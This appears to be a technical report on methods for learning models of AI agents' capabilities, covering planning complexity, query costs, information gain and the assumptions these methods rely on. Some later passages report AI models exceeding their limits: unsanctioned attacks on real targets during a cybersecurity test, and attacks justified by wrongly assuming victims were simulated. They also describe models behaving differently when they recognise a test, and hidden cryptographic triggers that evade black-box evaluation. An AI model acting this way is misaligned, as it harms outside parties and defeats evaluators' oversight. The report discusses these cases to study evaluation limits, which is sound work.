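The researchers also installed the method in a real autonomous car, where it puts a question mark over any feature that would be valuable to know. In one test drive, a traffic light turned green but the car did not move. A question mark appeared over the light, indicating that the car was still uncertain whether the light had changed.

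The planner needs more information here than in failure search. It needs the probabilities of outcomes and observations, or a simulator to learn from, as well as the agent's rewards and how it forms beliefs. The two versions with replanning also assume that the agent would make the best use of new information. If it would not, they describe the choices of a better agent than the one being tested. The version without replanning avoids this assumption but cannot show a choice that depends on planning ahead, such as taking the short route.

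A value of zero shows that extra information about a feature would not improve the agent's expected performance during the period tested, but the feature may still be a reason for the agent's choice. For example, while the light was still red, the car's display showed no question mark over the light because the car already had information about its color, even though the light was the reason the car was waiting.

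## What each method costs as the agent's world grows

AIA, QACE and PCML all use a planner to avoid scoring every possible query. The time an assessment takes depends on the number of queries, how long the planner takes to compute each one, and how long the agent takes to carry it out.

| Method | Number of queries | Computing a query | What the agent does per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA | 17 to 535 in the ten competition problems | Classical planning | One run of up to three instructions |
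| QACE | Up to three per pal tuple, plus retries | Non-deterministic planning | Five runs, each up to twice as long as the deepest policy |
| PCML | No useful limit proved | Tree search with 1,000 iterations | 25 runs of up to 20 capabilities |

The last column matters most when the agent is slow. Suppose a robot controlled by a language model takes 20 seconds to carry out one capability. A three-step AIA query would take a minute, and a full-length PCML query, with 500 executions, would take 2.8 hours. Bramblett and colleagues gave PCML up to two days for most agents, which would allow only 17 such queries at that speed. AIA also stores the agent's answers, so a repeated query takes no extra agent time.

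### How hard planning is in the worst case

A short description of a planning problem can represent a huge number of states. For example, twenty true-or-false facts allow about a million states. Computer scientists therefore ask how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, and no known method solves any of them in polynomial time.

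With 20 facts, the shortest plan can have up to about a million steps, but a program can check whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. It tries each state as the midpoint and checks whether the first half of the plan could reach that state and the second half could reach the goal from there. It checks each half by splitting it again, and after 20 rounds of splitting, each part is a single step. The program has to remember only about 20 midpoints at a time, but it repeats an enormous amount of work.

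Bylander showed that planning remains PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) builds on Bylander's results. Planning becomes easy if actions have no preconditions, or if each action changes one fact and requires only that certain facts be true. A slightly modified version of Blocksworld meets the second condition, because a planner can always unstack every block and then build the required towers from the bottom up. But finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, which matters to an assessor who wants to give a slow agent as few instructions as possible.

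*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) compares classical planning with harder kinds, in which the plan must be certain to reach the goal eventually.

| Kind of planning | Complexity | What the class allows |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome per action, known starting state (AIA) | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory |
| Several outcomes, full observation (QACE) | EXP-complete | Exponential time |
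| Uncertain state, no observation | EXPSPACE-complete | Exponential memory |
| Several outcomes, partial observation | 2-EXP-complete | Doubly exponential time |

Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for EXP-complete (also written EXPTIME-complete) problems, but they have not proved this for PSPACE-complete problems. The extra difficulty arises because a policy needs a suitable action after every possible outcome.

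Partial observation adds a separate difficulty because a planner that cannot tell which state the agent is in has to track every state the agent might be in. Twenty true-or-false facts give about a million states, but the number of possible sets of those states has more than 300,000 digits. All three assessment methods avoid this by assuming that the assessor can see every relevant fact.

Adding probabilities can make the problem unsolvable in general. Rintanen cites a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether a plan without observations reaches its goal with at least a given probability. PCML-E, the version of PCML that keeps exact probabilities, has a similar task because its instructions do not depend on earlier outcomes, but its limit of 20 capabilities keeps the search finite.

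### Testing a finite machine

An older problem shows why it helps to choose each test after seeing the last result. A tester has a complete description of a machine with finitely many states and tries to find out which state it started in by pressing buttons and observing the outputs.

Suppose a vending machine has four possible settings:

- **Button X** shows whether the setting is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4, and changes nothing.
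- **Button A** distinguishes 1 from 2. If the setting is 3 or 4, it gives the same output for both and changes both to the same new setting.
- **Button B** distinguishes 3 from 4, but does the same to 1 and 2.

No fixed sequence of buttons works for all four settings. Pressing A before B makes settings 3 and 4 indistinguishable, and pressing B before A does the same to settings 1 and 2. A tester who presses X and then chooses A or B according to the output needs only two presses.

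David Lee and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in *Testing Finite-State Machines* (1994) that a test is also much easier to compute when each input can depend on the outputs so far. Deciding whether a machine has a fixed input sequence that identifies its starting state is PSPACE-complete, but polynomial time is enough to find an adaptive test or show that none exists.

An assessor could combine all the candidate models into one large machine, with each model as a separate part, and try to find out which part matches the agent. "Polynomial" here refers to the number of states, and this machine would have about nine billion for the small agent with 282 million candidate models. AIA chooses each query after seeing the previous answers, but it never builds such a machine. QACE's policies can also adapt during a query. Unlike the tester, both methods can reset the simulator, so an instruction that hides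 a difference spoils only one query.

### Why planners usually find a query quickly

*Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) cautions that worst-case results may be a poor guide to the average problem, or to the problems most likely to occur in a particular field. Distinguishing queries are usually much easier to find than the worst case suggests, mainly because they are short. AIA's longest plans had three steps. With 50 possible instructions at each step, there are only 127,550 sequences of up to three steps, few enough for a computer to check them all.

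The assessor also chooses the starting state, so the planner can often begin close to a situation where the models disagree. To test whether a robot needs charge to pick up a can, the assessor can put an uncharged robot next to one. A planner that had to start with a charged robot in another room would first have to find a way to drain the robot's battery.

Merging two models adds less work than the size of the merged problem suggests. A world with 20 facts becomes a planning problem with 41, made up of two copies of each fact and a flag. The planner reaches its goal as soon as the copies differ, so until then it can encounter only the million or so states in which they match, out of about two trillion possible states.

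The number of facts and actions is a poor guide to planning time. In AIA's tests, each query took about 18 milliseconds for Barman and more than two seconds for Freecell, even though Barman has more pal tuples by the AIA paper's formula.

Planning is most likely to be slow when no distinguishing query exists, because the planner must then rule out every state it could reach before it can stop. AIA may repeat this search from up to 60 starting states.

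### Doubling the number of facts

The number of queries grows at very different rates depending on what kind of model the assessor wants to learn. For an agent with ten capabilities in a world with n facts, there are 2 × 10 × n pal tuples but 10 × 2^n combinations of a state and a capability.

| Facts | Pal tuples | State-capability pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 400 | 10,485,760 |
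| 30 | 600 | 10,737,418,240 |

AIA and QACE settle one tuple at a time, so doubling the number of facts about doubles the number of queries. Suppose each QACE query has five runs of six one-second steps, and each tuple takes three queries. The agent would then need 5 hours for 10 facts and 10 hours for 20.

PCML allows "or" in its conditions, so in the worst case it has to try every capability in every state. With 25 one-second runs per capability-state pair, this would take the agent 3 days for 10 facts and more than 8 years for 20.

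The worst case overstates PCML's work in most worlds, because many combinations of facts are impossible. Ten facts about which room a robot is in have 1,024 combinations, but only ten are possible if the robot is always in exactly one room. But PCML's list of capabilities also grows with the number of facts. In the experiments, each capability was an attempt to make a single fact true or false, so 20 facts could give up to 40 capabilities.

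AIA and QACE grow more slowly only because they rule out "or", so for some agents they may finish sooner with a wrong model.

### Models that work for any object

The number of facts itself grows quickly as a world gains objects. A lifted model avoids much of this growth by describing a capability in terms of slots, such as "the item" and "the location", instead of particular objects. A grounded model has separate entries for every object. The cafe robot shows how large the difference can be:

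| Cafe | Facts | Capabilities with slots filled in | Pal tuples in a grounded model | Pal tuples in a lifted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 locations, 2 items | 13 | 18 | 468 | 28 |
| 10 locations, 10 items | 122 | 290 | 70,760 | 28 |
| 41 locations, 50 items | 2,143 | 5,740 | 24.6 million | 28 |

An assessor using a lifted model can learn how the robot picks up one can and apply the result to every can in the cafe. The assessor can also use a small simulated world, as in the QACE experiments. This keeps planning manageable, because the planner has to consider every object in the simulator even with a lifted model.

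A lifted model still grows if its capabilities have more slots. QACE's Elevator Control Agent has capabilities with up to five slots. A predicate about two objects can apply to a five-slot capability in 20 ways, or 25 if both objects can be the same, and each way needs a precondition entry and an effect entry.

Lifting works only if the agent treats objects the same way whenever the user's vocabulary describes them the same way. The MiniGrid agent did not meet this condition when fetching its key. The SayCan robot tended to mix up two particular blocks, and a lifted rule about picking up "a block" would hide that error.

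An assessor can check for this by learning a model from some objects and testing its predictions on others. If the predictions fail, a new predicate may help. For example, if a robot drops only heavy cans, the user could add "the item is heavy" and still have a lifted model. If no such predicate explains the failures, the assessor needs separate entries for particular objects, and the work grows with the number of those objects.

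### The missing comparison with information gain

Verma and colleagues rule out information gain by counting models and queries. None of the AIA, QACE and PCML papers tests an information-gain method on the agents used in its experiments. The baselines in those experiments used random records, sampled goals and random sequences of capabilities.

AIA's results give a rough idea of how much such a method might improve on it. Blocksworld has 52 tuples by the smaller count, or 26 pairs of predicate and action. Each pair has seven possible descriptions, so if all models are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 26 × log₂ 7, or about 73 bits. AIA used 48 queries, so it gained about 1.5 bits per query. The same calculation gives between 1.3 and 1.7 bits for all six problems that have a smaller count. AIA already gains more per query than perfect yes-or-no questions, which would give one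 bit each, because the agent's answers include the whole final state.

An assessor using information gain could still save many queries by testing several entries at once. Suppose an action works in a known state and depends on only 2 of 100 facts. Changing one fact at a time takes 100 runs. The assessor could instead change 50 facts together. If the action still works, none of the 50 matters. If it fails, at least one does, and the assessor splits that group in half and tests again. This strategy finds both facts in at most 17 runs.

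An information-gain method would favor such tests because their answers are hard to predict, but a planner comparing two models that differ in one entry gives them no preference.

The saving depends on knowing that few facts matter. If the action depended on 50 of the 100 facts, almost every group test would fail, and changing one fact at a time would be about as good. Changing many facts together can also create an impossible state, such as one where the robot is in no room.

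Researchers could measure the difference by running AIA's elimination procedure twice on the same agents, once with the planner's queries and once with queries chosen by estimated information gain. They would need to report all three quantities, because a method that uses half as many queries may take longer to choose them.

### Estimating information gain from samples

An assessor can estimate information gain without listing every model or query. With a sample of 1,000 models and 10 candidate queries, the assessor simulates 10,000 answers, compared with more than 100 billion to score every query for the small agent.

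*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in a version of Battleship. A "captain" tries to sink ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. On each turn, the captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a "spotter" who can see the whole board. The captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots.

To choose a question, their program does the following:

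1. It keeps a sample of possible boards, giving more weight to those that fit the answers so far.
2. A language model suggests up to 10 questions.
3. The program translates each question into Python code and runs the code on every sampled board.
4. It calculates the expected information gain from the weighted share of boards that give the answer "yes", and picks the question with the highest gain.

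The spotter sometimes makes mistakes. If *p* is the share of "yes" boards, ε is the probability of a wrong answer, and h is the entropy of a two-way choice, the gain is

gain = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − h(ε)

The researchers set ε to 0.1, so a question that splits the boards evenly gives 0.53 bits, the maximum. A question whose answer is "yes" on 30 percent of the boards gives 0.46 bits, and one whose answer is "yes" on 10 percent gives 0.21.

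Choosing questions this way raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits, and the best result was 94.2 percent of the maximum. It also nearly eliminated questions whose answers the captain could already work out. For Llama-4-Scout, a small language model, the share of such questions fell from 18.5 to 0.2 percent.

Asking better questions barely improved the captains' aim on its own, because the weaker language models made poor use of the answers. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8 to 82 percent. With this help, Llama-4-Scout also beat GPT-5 in 67 percent of games at about 1 percent of GPT-5's cost. An assessor using information gain would also need a reliable way to update the model after each answer, which AIA and QACE already have.

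The program looks one step ahead to decide whether to ask or shoot. It estimates the chance of a hit after asking the best question and multiplies it by 0.95, to favor acting sooner. If the result is higher than the current chance of a hit, it asks. For example, if the chance is 40 percent now and would be 50 percent after the question, the program asks because 47.5 is higher than 40. An assessor could use a similar rule to decide when further queries are no longer worthwhile.

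MAX, the exploration method described earlier, uses estimated information gain as the reward for a planner that looks many steps ahead. This helps when the agent has to do several things before an informative test is possible. One-step lookahead was enough in Battleship, where the captain can ask about any part of the board at any time.

### Problems with sampling

The program needs possible boards that fit the answers so far, and a programmer can write code to generate them for Battleship. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”* (2026) reports that the researchers consider the game a somewhat simple test and want to try settings with far more options.

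Sampling models of an agent is harder. If each answer rules out half of the remaining models, only about one in a million randomly chosen models will fit 20 answers. The assessor therefore has to build new samples from those that already fit. A failed instruction makes this harder, because it shows that at least one precondition was false but not which one.

A sample can also leave out the correct model. If an unusual kind of behavior accounts for 1 in 10,000 of the plausible models, a sample of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of missing it. The assessor would then see no reason to test for it.

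The candidate queries have a similar weakness. If an informative test requires one particular sequence of five instructions from a list of ten, a random sequence has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching it, but a planner can work backward from the disagreement or follow a heuristic toward it. An assessor could combine the two approaches by using a planner to generate several distinguishing queries and a sample of models to choose the most informative.

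### Language models that choose queries

A language model can also suggest queries without a planner or a formal list of hypotheses. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested how well GPT-4o could identify hidden programs, rules for strings of symbols, and mathematical equations. Its performance stopped improving after about 10 randomly chosen examples, even when it had 100, but kept improving when it could choose up to 50 queries of its own.

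However, when Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o's queries and their answers to a program that updates the probabilities of hypotheses mathematically, they were not always more useful to it than random examples. Another copy of GPT-4o also learned less from them than the copy that had chosen them. Part of the benefit therefore came from forming a hypothesis and testing it, and an assessor who used GPT-4o only to supply queries for a separate learning program might lose that part.

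Newer models did well on BBQ-Bench, a similar test in which Wu, Zhang and Zhang asked language models to identify 20 hidden functions. Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5 percent of the tasks and beat a group of 12 first-year MIT students. It identified 3*a* − 10*b* + 5*c* in three queries and a cubic equation in four, the minimum needed in each case to determine the coefficients.

When models failed, it was often because they settled on a wrong hypothesis too early and chose queries that could not disprove it. In one task, the function shifted the letters of a string by amounts that depended on their alphabetical order. GPT-4.1 kept testing strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order, so it concluded that position in the string determined the shift. It finally tried an unsorted string on query 19 but didn't notice that the result contradicted its hypothesis.

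More data seemed to make GPT-4.1 worse at this task. It guessed the function in 13 of 200 attempts from the initial examples alone, but in only 4 of 182 rounds when it could make queries. A planner that compares two models avoids this mistake because it accepts only queries on which the models disagree.

Newer language models have replaced the ones in both studies, and Wu and colleagues found that scores were rising quickly, so current models probably make fewer of these errors. But the hidden functions gave a definite answer to any input, whereas an agent may have to take a long series of uncertain steps before it reaches the situation the assessor wants to test.

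### Which method to use

When the agent answers quickly, a planner is usually the better choice. AIA found all 370 queries for the Rovers problem in about two seconds of computing time, so spending a minute on each query to make it more informative would be wasteful. A planner is also better for reaching situations that require many specific steps, and for proving that two models make the same predictions.

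Spending more time choosing queries makes sense when each run is slow. Suppose a real robot takes 10 minutes to answer a query, and estimating information gain adds 1 minute. This saves time overall if it reduces the number of queries by more than 9 percent. Information gain is also more useful when the assessor has good reason to think some models are much more likely than others, or needs to estimate probabilities, which AIA and QACE do not use to choose queries.

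Language models are most useful for suggesting queries when the assessor has no formal description of the agent to plan with. If the assessor has at least a few candidate models of the agent that can predict its answers, it is worth simulating each suggested query on them first and discarding any for which they all predict the same answer.

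## Assumptions the methods depend on and what happens without them

AIA, QACE and PCML can learn a model from a limited number of tests only because they assume a good deal about the agent, its world and the assessor's equipment. When an assumption is false, the assessor may not notice, because a wrong model can still fit every answer the agent has given.

### The vocabulary has to cover what matters

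All three methods assume that the user's predicates can express the agent's behavior. If one is missing, a completely reliable agent can look random.

Suppose the cafe robot's gripper heats up whenever it lifts something and cools down when the robot drives somewhere else. The robot always succeeds in picking up an item if the gripper is cool and never does if it is hot, but the user's vocabulary has no predicate for the gripper's temperature. A query policy has the robot pick up a can, put it back and try to pick it up again. The first pick-up works and the second does nothing. After five runs, QACE has recorded ten attempts from what looks like the same state, five of them successful, so it estimates a success rate of 50 percent.

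If the policy had included a drive between the two pick-ups, the estimate would have been 100 percent. The 50 percent estimate is also misleading for a user deciding whether to retry. If pick-ups failed at random half the time, there would be only a 3 percent chance that five more attempts would all fail, but this robot will keep failing until someone sends it to another table. Adding the predicate "the gripper is hot" gives a simple deterministic model in which *pick-item* requires a cool gripper and makes it hot, and *move* cools it.

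Repeating the query would only confirm the 50 percent. The assessor could instead sort the attempts by what the robot did just before each one, since a random failure would not depend on that. The assessor could also return the simulator to the same raw state, including the temperature, and repeat the instruction. If the result never varies from one raw state but does vary between raw states with the same predicates, the vocabulary omits something that affects the result. This check would help with the MiniGrid agent, whose model recorded only which quarter of the grid the agent was in.

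Neither check identifies the missing predicate. Verma et al. and Bramblett et al. both take the vocabulary as given and leave learning new predicates to other research.

### Simulators and real-world tests

All three methods rely on a simulator that the assessor can reset. Without one, the assessor has to create each starting state by hand. Testing whether a robot needs charge means running down its battery, and five runs of a query in which the robot may drop a plate can use up five plates. The assessor also can't check for missing predicates, because nobody can put a real cafe back into exactly the same state.

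If the simulator is unfaithful, for example because its plates are never slippery, the learned model can match the simulated robot perfectly and still be wrong about the real one. To check for this, the assessor can test a random sample of the model's predictions on the real robot. If 60 randomly chosen predictions are all correct, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of such predictions are wrong.

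Real-world queries can also be dangerous. A distinguishing query leads the agent to a situation where the assessor does not know what will happen, and QACE tests preconditions by making them false. To learn whether *move* requires a clear path, it might tell the robot to drive while someone is standing in the way. Verma and colleagues leave the question of when real-world queries are safe to future work. An assessor could forbid any instruction that might cause harm under one of the remaining candidate models, but the final model would then be incomplete for the most dangerous situations.

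Recent tests of language models show that the risk is real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access during a cybersecurity test, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

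### Errors in reading the state

The methods assume the assessor can see every relevant fact and that the abstraction function always reports it correctly. A fact the assessor cannot see, such as whether a cupboard is locked, has the same effect as a missing predicate.

Misreadings harm AIA the most because it discards models permanently. If each query depends on one crucial reading and 1 percent of readings are wrong, there is a 63 percent chance over 100 queries that at least one wrong reading leads AIA to reject a correct setting. Taking each reading three times and accepting the majority lowers this chance to about 3 percent.

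This remedy works only if the errors are independent. The earlier test for whether one block lies on another gives the same wrong result whenever a third block sits between them, so repeating it doesn't help. OHCAM lowers a hypothesis's probability instead of discarding it, but this has the same limit, because an error that always recurs will eventually outweigh the correct evidence.

In QACE, a misreading can look like a rare outcome. Suppose the abstraction function wrongly reports a flat battery after 1 percent of pick-ups. There is a 39 percent chance that this happens at least once in 50 pick-ups, which would lead QACE to add a battery failure to the model. With 500 pick-ups, the chance is over 99 percent. The assessor needs more runs to find rare outcomes, but more runs also produce more false ones. Ignoring any outcome that is no more common than the known error rate would remove most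 of the false ones, along with any real outcomes that are equally rare.

### Conditions that contain "or"

AIA and QACE describe each precondition as a list of requirements that must all hold, so they can learn a wrong model of a robot that runs on either battery or mains power. Sometimes the user can fix this by defining a predicate such as "the robot has power", which is true when the robot is charged or plugged in. But the user has to know in advance that either power source is enough.

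An assessor who doesn't know whether an action's precondition is a plain list of facts can repeat the test from a second state in which the action works. If the two starting states lead to different preconditions, the true condition is not a plain list. With ten facts, each additional starting state takes about ten more tests, and the assessor may still miss an alternative condition that none of the starting states reveals.

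PCML drops the assumption. Bramblett and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean a room if it has a vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger. When this condition holds, there are three possible outcomes:

| Probability | Room | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Clean | Has a flat battery |
| 25% | Clean | Ends up at the charger |
| 25% | Not cleaned | Has a flat battery |

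PCML can also learn a different set of outcomes for states that do not meet the condition, whereas AIA and QACE learn a single set for each capability.

### Finding a state where a capability works

AIA and QACE need a state where the capability works, and finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Suppose a robot can open a door only when every switch in a set is in the right position, and each attempt takes one second. Trying the combinations in random order would take six days on average with 20 switches and 17 years with 30.

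Until the assessor finds the right combination, the robot behaves exactly like one that cannot open the door. The assessor therefore cannot justifiably report that the robot lacks this capability, no matter how many attempts have failed.

Verma and colleagues say that in practice QACE's exploration always found a working example of at least one capability. In their proof, they also list three other sources for such an example: random records of the agent's behavior, a state in which every capability works, and asking the agent for a suitable state. The manufacturer could also supply one successful example of each capability, which would replace the whole search. This option is less useful if the assessor suspects that the agent has capabilities its manufacturer doesn't know about or won't disclose.

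### Agents that change during the assessment

The methods combine answers from different times, so they assume that the agent stays the same. Suppose a robot learns from practice, and its success rate rises from 60 percent in the first half of the assessment to 90 percent in the second. The estimate will be about 75 percent, which is too low for the robot the user receives. The problem is more serious for AIA, which may reject a model because of an early failure and never reconsider it after the robot improves.

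If possible, the assessor should freeze the agent's software and clear its memory between queries. Otherwise, repeating some early queries at the end can show whether the agent has changed. With 50 attempts at the start and 50 at the end, a rise from 30 successes to 45 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. If the agent has changed, differential assessment can update the old model instead of building a new one.

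QACE also assumes a static environment, in which only the agent changes anything. If a customer takes a can off the table just before the robot reaches it, QACE will count the can's removal as a possible outcome of the robot's action.

### Agents that recognize a test

An assessment is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in use as it did in the tests. A fixed control program that does not respond to signs of a test meets this condition, but an agent based on a language model may not. For example, a robot might carry drinks slowly when it seems to be in a simulator and hurry in a busy cafe. A model that gave a 1 percent chance of a spill could then be accurate for the simulator but wrong for the cafe, and more queries in the simulator would not correct it.

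Advanced language models have become better at recognizing tests. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a particularly clear example, as cheema notes in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

A model can notice that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity to check whether awareness of a test affected what the model did. The analysis linked such awareness to a specific choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior tests, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

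An assessor without access to the agent's internals can run the same query in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If the results differ, the agent responds to those signs. If they don't, it may still be responding to signs that both versions share. Records from ordinary use are a better check, because the assessor can compare them with the learned model's predictions.

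An agent may also behave worse in a test because it believes the situation is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI cybersecurity incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

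### When a finite number of tests is enough

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* examines what an assessor can conclude about an agent from its answers alone. This depends on whether the assessor wants to estimate an average or establish a rule without exceptions.

Average failure rates are easier to estimate, because random tests can estimate how often an agent fails in a given environment regardless of how the agent works internally. The paper shows that the same tests can serve several environments if the environments overlap.

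Suppose a robot drops 2 percent of cans and 20 percent of plates. In one cafe, it handles 90 percent cans and 10 percent plates, and in another the reverse. An assessor can test the robot on equal numbers of cans and plates, then weight the results by each cafe's mix. This gives a drop rate of 3.8 percent for the first cafe (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%) and 18.2 percent for the second.

The number of tests this takes is at most proportional to

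(1 + V) × log(*m*/*f*) / *a*²

where *m* is the number of environments, *a* is the largest acceptable error, and *f* is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. V measures how badly the best single mix of tests fits the environment it suits least. If an environment contains each kind of test with probability *p* and the mix contains it with probability *q*, the misfit is the sum of (*p* − *q*)²/*q*. For the two cafes, V is 0.4²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 0.64.

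Adding 48 more cafes with proportions between these two would leave V at 0.64, so the number of tests would grow only logarithmically with the number of cafes. If each of the 50 cafes used a different kind of item, the tests would have nothing in common, and the assessor would need about 50 times as many as for one cafe.

A robot can perform well on average and still have a few serious failures, so a user may want to know that it never fails. The paper proves that tests cannot establish this in general, even for Boolean circuits of bounded size, which are simple networks of logic gates with true-or-false inputs.

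Suppose a circuit has 30 inputs, which allow about a billion combinations, and the assessor wants to count the combinations on which the circuit fails. The circuit might never fail, or it might fail on 1,001 consecutive combinations starting at an unknown point. A circuit of the second kind can be small, because it only has to check whether its input, read as a number, lies between two limits.

With 268,000 queries, the assessor has at most a 25 percent chance of hitting a failure. If every query misses, the two circuits give identical answers, so the assessor must give the same estimate for both. No estimate is within 500 of both 0 and 1,001. If the two circuits are equally likely, any method has at least a 37.5 percent chance of being off by more than 500. Choosing each query after seeing the previous answers does not help, because the answers give no information about where the failures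 are until a query hits one.

### Contexts that are rare in tests

Failures matter more if they are rare in tests but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Vishal Srivastava, 2026; not the Siddharth Srivastava who worked on AIA, QACE and PCML) studies agents that behave safely except in a hidden context. One example is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow, although its owner lives in a snowy region.

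If one random test in 1,000 involves snow, the assessor needs 1,000 tests on average to see a snowy one, and about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Until then, a car that is dangerous in snow looks the same as a safe one. For *m* random tests, the assessor's average error in estimating the risk, for at least one of the two cars, is at least

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is the share of tests that involve snow, δ is the share of real trips that do, and L is the increase in risk that snow causes.

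Suppose half of the owner's trips are in snow, and the dangerous car makes a serious error on 40 percent of those trips and on no others, so its true risk is 20 percent. The safe car's risk is zero. After 100 tests, the lower bound on the error is 4.5 percentage points. The error would be larger in practice because in 90 percent of cases the assessor would have seen no snow, and a guess of 10 percent, halfway between the two risks, would be wrong by 10 points for either car.

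Planning removes this problem if the vocabulary includes snow, because the assessor can start a query on a snowy road. The problem remains for contexts that the vocabulary leaves out. In the extreme case, the agent recognizes every test, so the context "this is not a test" never occurs during the assessment. Then ε is zero, and no number of queries will reveal what the agent does in that context.

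Srivastava also considers assessors who choose their queries. If the inputs that trigger unsafe behavior are scattered at random, every query has the same chance of finding one, so choosing queries carefully doesn't help. With one trigger per 1,000 inputs, 100 queries have at most a 10 percent chance of finding one. But triggers scattered this way are, on average, just as rare in use, so the lower bound on the assessor's error in the car example is less than 0.01 percentage points. This result is therefore much less worrying than the one for random tests.

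Srivastava uses cryptography to make the triggers common in use but almost impossible to find. The agent misbehaves only when its input contains a valid code, and making a valid code for a given message requires a secret key. Real users' inputs all contain valid codes, but an assessor without the key could not find one in any reasonable time. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the assessor having no other way to produce a matching message and code. Srivastava notes that these are worst cases and do not show that ordinary trained models behave this way.

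### How the planning methods get around these limits

The impossibility proof for circuits depends on failures being possible anywhere, which AIA and QACE assume is not the case. A world with 30 true-or-false facts allows about 206 trillion plain lists of requirements, since each fact can be required to be true, required to be false or left out. The number of possible conditions of any kind is far larger, with more than 323 million digits.

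The members of the small class are also easy to tell apart. A precondition that requires even a single fact rules out half of all states, and requiring more facts rules out more, so an agent with such a precondition cannot fail on only 1,001 combinations out of a billion. Testing ten random states would reveal a one-fact precondition 99.9 percent of the time. If outcomes are deterministic, 30 further runs from a state where the capability works are enough to find the whole precondition.

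The paper on finite tests gives a similar example. A parity function is true when an odd number of the variables in some chosen set are true. An agent that uses the wrong set is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will expose it. In both cases, the structure of the class lets the assessor use the tested situations to draw conclusions about the untested ones.

PCML doesn't have this advantage, because it allows any condition that the predicates can express. It has to allow for an agent that fails in 1,001 scattered states, so PCML must try every state the agent can reach to be certain of finding them. Its guarantee covers many more agents than QACE's, but an assessor is much less likely to finish the required tests.

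If the agent lies outside the assumed class, the correctness theorems no longer apply. Suppose a robot picks up items in all but 1,001 of a billion states. If those states are randomly distributed, an assessor who starts from a working state and changes each of the state's 30 facts in turn has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of seeing a failure. The learned model will almost certainly have no preconditions for *pick-item*. This is correct for all but about one state in a million, which may be good enough for most users. But if a user's cafe is always in one of the 1,001 states, the robot will never pick up anything there.

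The assessor can test the finished model in new situations drawn at random from those the user expects to meet. If all of 3,000 deterministic predictions are correct, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the model is wrong in fewer than one such situation in 1,000. This conclusion holds whatever kind of condition the agent follows, provided the agent behaves in the tests as it does in use. The testing takes about a hundred times as many runs as finding the precondition did.
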